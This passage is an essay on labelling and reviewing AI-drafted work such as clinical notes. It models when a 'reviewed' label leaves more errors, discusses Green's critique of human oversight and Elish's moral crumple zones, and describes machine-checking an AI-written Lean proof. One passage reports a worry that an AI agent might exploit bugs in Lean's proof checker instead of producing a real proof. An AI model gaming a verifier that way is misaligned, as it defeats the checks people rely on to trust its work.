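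VulnCheck, a security firm, used the ledger to question Anthropic's claim at the time that 91.4 percent of reviewed findings were real. It counted more withdrawn or duplicate entries than fixed ones. The count does not refute the claim, because Anthropic's definition treats a duplicate as a real flaw, and an entry can also be withdrawn when an edit gives it a new hash. But VulnCheck could raise the question only because the ledger still showed the withdrawn and duplicate entries. The current rate of 94.2 percent may also not hold for the unreviewed candidates. Anthropic gives priority to severe flaws, so the reviewed ones are probably not a random sample.

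### How a "reviewed" label can leave more errors

A small model can express the objection that readers relax. Let *e* be the share of drafts with an error and *q* the share of those errors that review removes. Let *c₀* be the share of errors that a downstream reader catches in a draft with no label, and *c₁* the share of the remaining errors that the reader catches in a draft labelled "reviewed".

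missed errors without review = *e*(1 − *c₀*)

missed errors with review and a label = *e*(1 − *q*)(1 − *c₁*)

The error rate appears in both and cancels, so review with a label reduces missed errors only if

(1 − *q*)(1 − *c₁*) < 1 − *c₀*

which is the same as *q* > (*c₀* − *c₁*) ÷ (1 − *c₁*).

Suppose a draft contains 100 errors, and readers catch half the errors in unlabelled drafts but only a tenth in drafts labelled "reviewed". With no review, readers miss 50 errors. If a review removes 30 and the draft is then labelled, readers miss 63 of the remaining 70, so the hospital pays for a review and ends up with 13 more errors in its records. Under these assumptions, a review is worth labelling only if it removes more than 0.4 ÷ 0.9, or about 44 percent, of the errors.

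Real reviews may well fall below that threshold, since doctors who edited AI-drafted replies to patients caught only about a third of the planted errors. But the figures for readers are invented, and no published experiment seems to have measured them for AI drafts. If the label lowered the readers' catch rate only from 50 to 40 percent, a review that removed 17 percent of errors would be enough to offset the drop.

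The result also depends on how well readers could have checked the work themselves. A night nurse with no access to the recording of a consultation might catch at most 10 percent of the errors in a note. Even if the label stopped her from checking, a review that removed more than 10 percent of the errors would leave fewer than if she had checked an unreviewed note. The label is most dangerous when it reassures a reader who would otherwise have checked well, such as a pharmacist with the patient's chart open.

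Review can fail to help even if nobody becomes less careful, because reviewers and readers may catch the same obvious errors. If a reader alone would catch 50 of 100 errors, and a reviewer first removes 30 of those 50, an equally careful reader catches the other 20. That leaves 50 errors, the same number as without review. A reviewer helps most by looking for errors that readers cannot detect, for instance by replaying a recording that only the reviewer has.

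In this model, the same 30 percent review with no label would leave 35 missed errors, if readers stayed as careful as before and the reviewer's catches did not overlap with theirs. But staff usually learn what their own hospital reviews, so withholding the label would not keep them vigilant for long. A narrow label is more practical. "Doses checked by a pharmacist" gives readers a reason to relax about the doses, where *q* is probably high, but not about the diagnosis.

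A graded scheme also puts a warning on drafts that nobody checked, which could offset some of the harm. Suppose the hospital reviews a fifth of its drafts, with the same weak review and the same relaxed readers. Of 100 errors, 20 are in the reviewed drafts, and about 13 of those get past both reviewer and reader. The other 80 are in drafts marked "unreviewed". If the warning raises readers' catch rate on those drafts from 50 to just over 53 percent, the scheme leaves fewer errors than having no review and no labels. That is a small increase, but there is little evidence that a warning would produce it.

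### Does a low tier license release?

The model assumes that the hospital will use the drafts. Opponents of labels worry more about the decision to use the drafts at all. A health service that would never knowingly send out a letter nobody had read might send one labelled "AI draft, not reviewed" and feel it had acted responsibly.

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) made a similar argument about human review. He surveyed 41 policy documents on government algorithms, such as those that score a defendant's risk of reoffending. Twenty restricted only decisions made "solely" by machine, so an agency could avoid the restriction by adding a token human reviewer. Fourteen relied on officials' discretion to overrule the algorithm. The other seven called for "meaningful" human involvement, but none defined it precisely.

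Green first objects that people are mostly bad at this kind of oversight. London police judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges do overrule risk scores, but often to detain people whose scores favored release.

His second objection is that if the human check does not work, requiring it makes a faulty tool acceptable without making it safer. In *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin's highest court let judges consult a commercial risk score when sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion and the score came with a list of concerns about it. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed it without the score. Green points out that a score is useful only if it can change some sentences, and then it needs to be accurate enough to deserve that influence. The list of concerns did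 not establish whether the score could change a sentence or whether it was accurate enough to do so.

The list was in effect a warning label, and the case shows how a label can replace a decision about whether to use something at all. Someone should have to make that decision for AI drafts too, separately from deciding how to label them.

Green's argument has some good replies. An "unreviewed" label does not imply that a human checked the draft, so it avoids the false comfort he describes, although a "human reviewed" label can still provide plenty of it. His evidence also comes largely from predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, which nobody can look up. Green argues that judging a prediction is harder than making one. But a draft usually describes something that has already happened, so a reviewer with a recording of the event can check details such as whether a traffic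 light was amber.

His own evidence is also mixed. He cites an evaluation of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the tool's errors. He also thinks some designs could improve oversight, such as having people make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's. But he adds that even perfect oversight would not justify a tool that is unjust when it works. This objection is serious for police facial recognition but weaker for an AI scribe, because patients want accurate clinical notes.

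Green would put the burden of proof on the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one and show by experiment that people can oversee it, ideally by testing lay people in a lab first and then the staff who will do the job. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's case, and the agency would keep monitoring the human checks afterwards. Labels could still be used, but a hospital could not print "clinician reviewed" until it had measured what its clinicians' reviews catch, a requirement few existing schemes would meet.

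### Who takes the blame?

Green also argues that human oversight shifts blame downwards. In Detroit, police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined the detective. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time, and he and the vendors had more say over its use than the detective did.

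*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) calls someone in the detective's position a "moral crumple zone", meaning a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Here, the person absorbs the blame, which protects the system's reputation.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and the press blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for the water level in the reactor core, the indicator the operators relied on was misleading, and managers had kept the plant running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

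Aircraft autopilots are a closer parallel to sign-off. Elish describes certification rules under which an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. After that, only the pilot can officially fail. AI drafting software with a "sign" button could come to be treated the same way. Once the vendor had supplied a draft and a chance to correct it, the doctor would be responsible for any remaining error, even if the hospital gave her thirty seconds per note.

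A review label with a name on it makes it easier to blame the reviewer, because it records who signed and usually nothing about the conditions of the review. But the person nearest the failure does not always get the blame. Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Journalists and plaintiffs blamed the manufacturer's product. The technicians had no way of knowing that the machine had malfunctioned, and by the time the story became public, investigators had traced the fault to software after months of work.

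Labels could be fairer to reviewers if they also recorded the conditions of the review. Elish thinks certification can help trace responsibility if it covers how people and machines work together, not just the software. A hospital's review record could include how many notes the doctor had to sign that day, how long she had, whether she could replay the recording, and who set those conditions. An investigator could then tell a careless doctor from one who couldn't have checked the notes properly. Managers have little reason to volunteer this information, so a regulator or an insurer would probably have to demand it.

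Removing names altogether would go too far. People check more carefully when they are answerable for the result, and the engineers in the Hyatt case deserved much of the blame they got. Institutions should hold people, including the managers who decided how much review there would be, responsible for what they could control.

### When a machine check can replace a reader

If human review is scarce, often weak and sometimes unfair to the reviewer, a machine check may be better where one is available. The clearest recent case is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, that Levent Alpöge released on 20 November 2026. AI wrote it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The proof has 17 million lines, so reading it at one line a second without stopping would take more than six months.

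A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. They had checked four things:

1. The statement being proved really is the Riemann hypothesis. Experts in number theory and Lean had already vetted its wording in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same result.
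3. The code proves that exact statement. Two independent tools compared the two.
4. Every step is valid. Several proof checkers, some of them by third parties and in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

People had to read only the statement and the definitions it relies on, and the machines checked the rest more reliably than any referee could have.

Even so, the communities relied on more than one program. Breitner (2026) describes in *Riemann con leche* how AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026 and found several in Lean's kernel, the small program that has to approve every proof, and in other checkers. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of finding a real proof, although Breitner had not seen one do so unprompted. He wrote a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof, and the communities used it on Alpöge's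 code.

The label "Checked in Lean" can still be an overstatement on other work. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that compiles but is false, because it doesn't exclude zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any proof of it. A worse mistake would make the statement true but trivial, since Lean would then accept the proof and only a person who read the statement would notice.

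The post also covers 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code. For about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, let alone prove it. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader told only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume so. As with "expert reviewed", the label suggests a broader check than the one that was done.

People still have to check the statement of an AI-written proof, including the definitions it relies on, so a shorter statement leaves them less work. Another AI-written proof covers the classification of finite simple groups, an enormous theorem in algebra. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's writer had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully.

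A machine check can replace a tier of human review if people can define "correct" exactly, the definition is short enough for them to check, and the machine tests the exact version in use against all of it. The Riemann proof met all three conditions. A clinical note as a whole does not, because no program can work out what the doctor and patient agreed from the words "Continue tacrolimus".

Software can check some parts of a note. For example, it can confirm at any hour that every drug in a discharge letter is on the patient's current list and that each dose is within the permitted range. A hospital should leave these checks to software so that reviewers can spend their time on the rest. The label should then name the test, as in "doses within permitted range", because a dose can be within the range and still be wrong for the patient.

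### What would make a label binding

Most of the harm described in the case against labels comes from labels that don't affect what people do with a draft. If a draft marked "unreviewed" goes everywhere a reviewed one does, the label is only a disclaimer. For a label to restrict what people do, an institution would need at least four rules.

The first is a minimum tier for each use, which software enforces. Setting the minimum is easier than keeping to it when there are too many drafts. If a hospital has 250 high-stakes drafts and time to review 200, it can find more reviewers, have staff write some documents themselves or delay the last 50. The minimum isn't binding if the hospital can lower the tier instead. Emergencies will require exceptions, and the hospital should log and count them, because a steady rise would mean that staff were using them routinely.

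The hospital should regularly re-review a random sample of drafts from every tier, including the lowest. If 10 percent of unreviewed drafts contain errors and 4 percent of similar reviewed drafts do, review is removing about 60 percent of them, so *q* is about 0.6. The audit could also count how many of the remaining errors downstream staff had already spotted, which gives a rough value for *c₁*. If *q* is below the model's threshold, the hospital should fix the review or stop using the label.

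Labels also need to expire, both on a set date and whenever the drafting system changes. A new model may make fewer but less obvious errors, so the hospital should treat its measured catch rates as out of date after each change.

Finally, false labels must have consequences, including for the people who set the workload. Suppose a careful review takes three minutes, and a manager gives one doctor an hour to review 60 notes. She can carefully review only 20. If all 60 come back marked "clinician reviewed", an inspector can tell that something is wrong without opening a note, and should start by questioning the manager.
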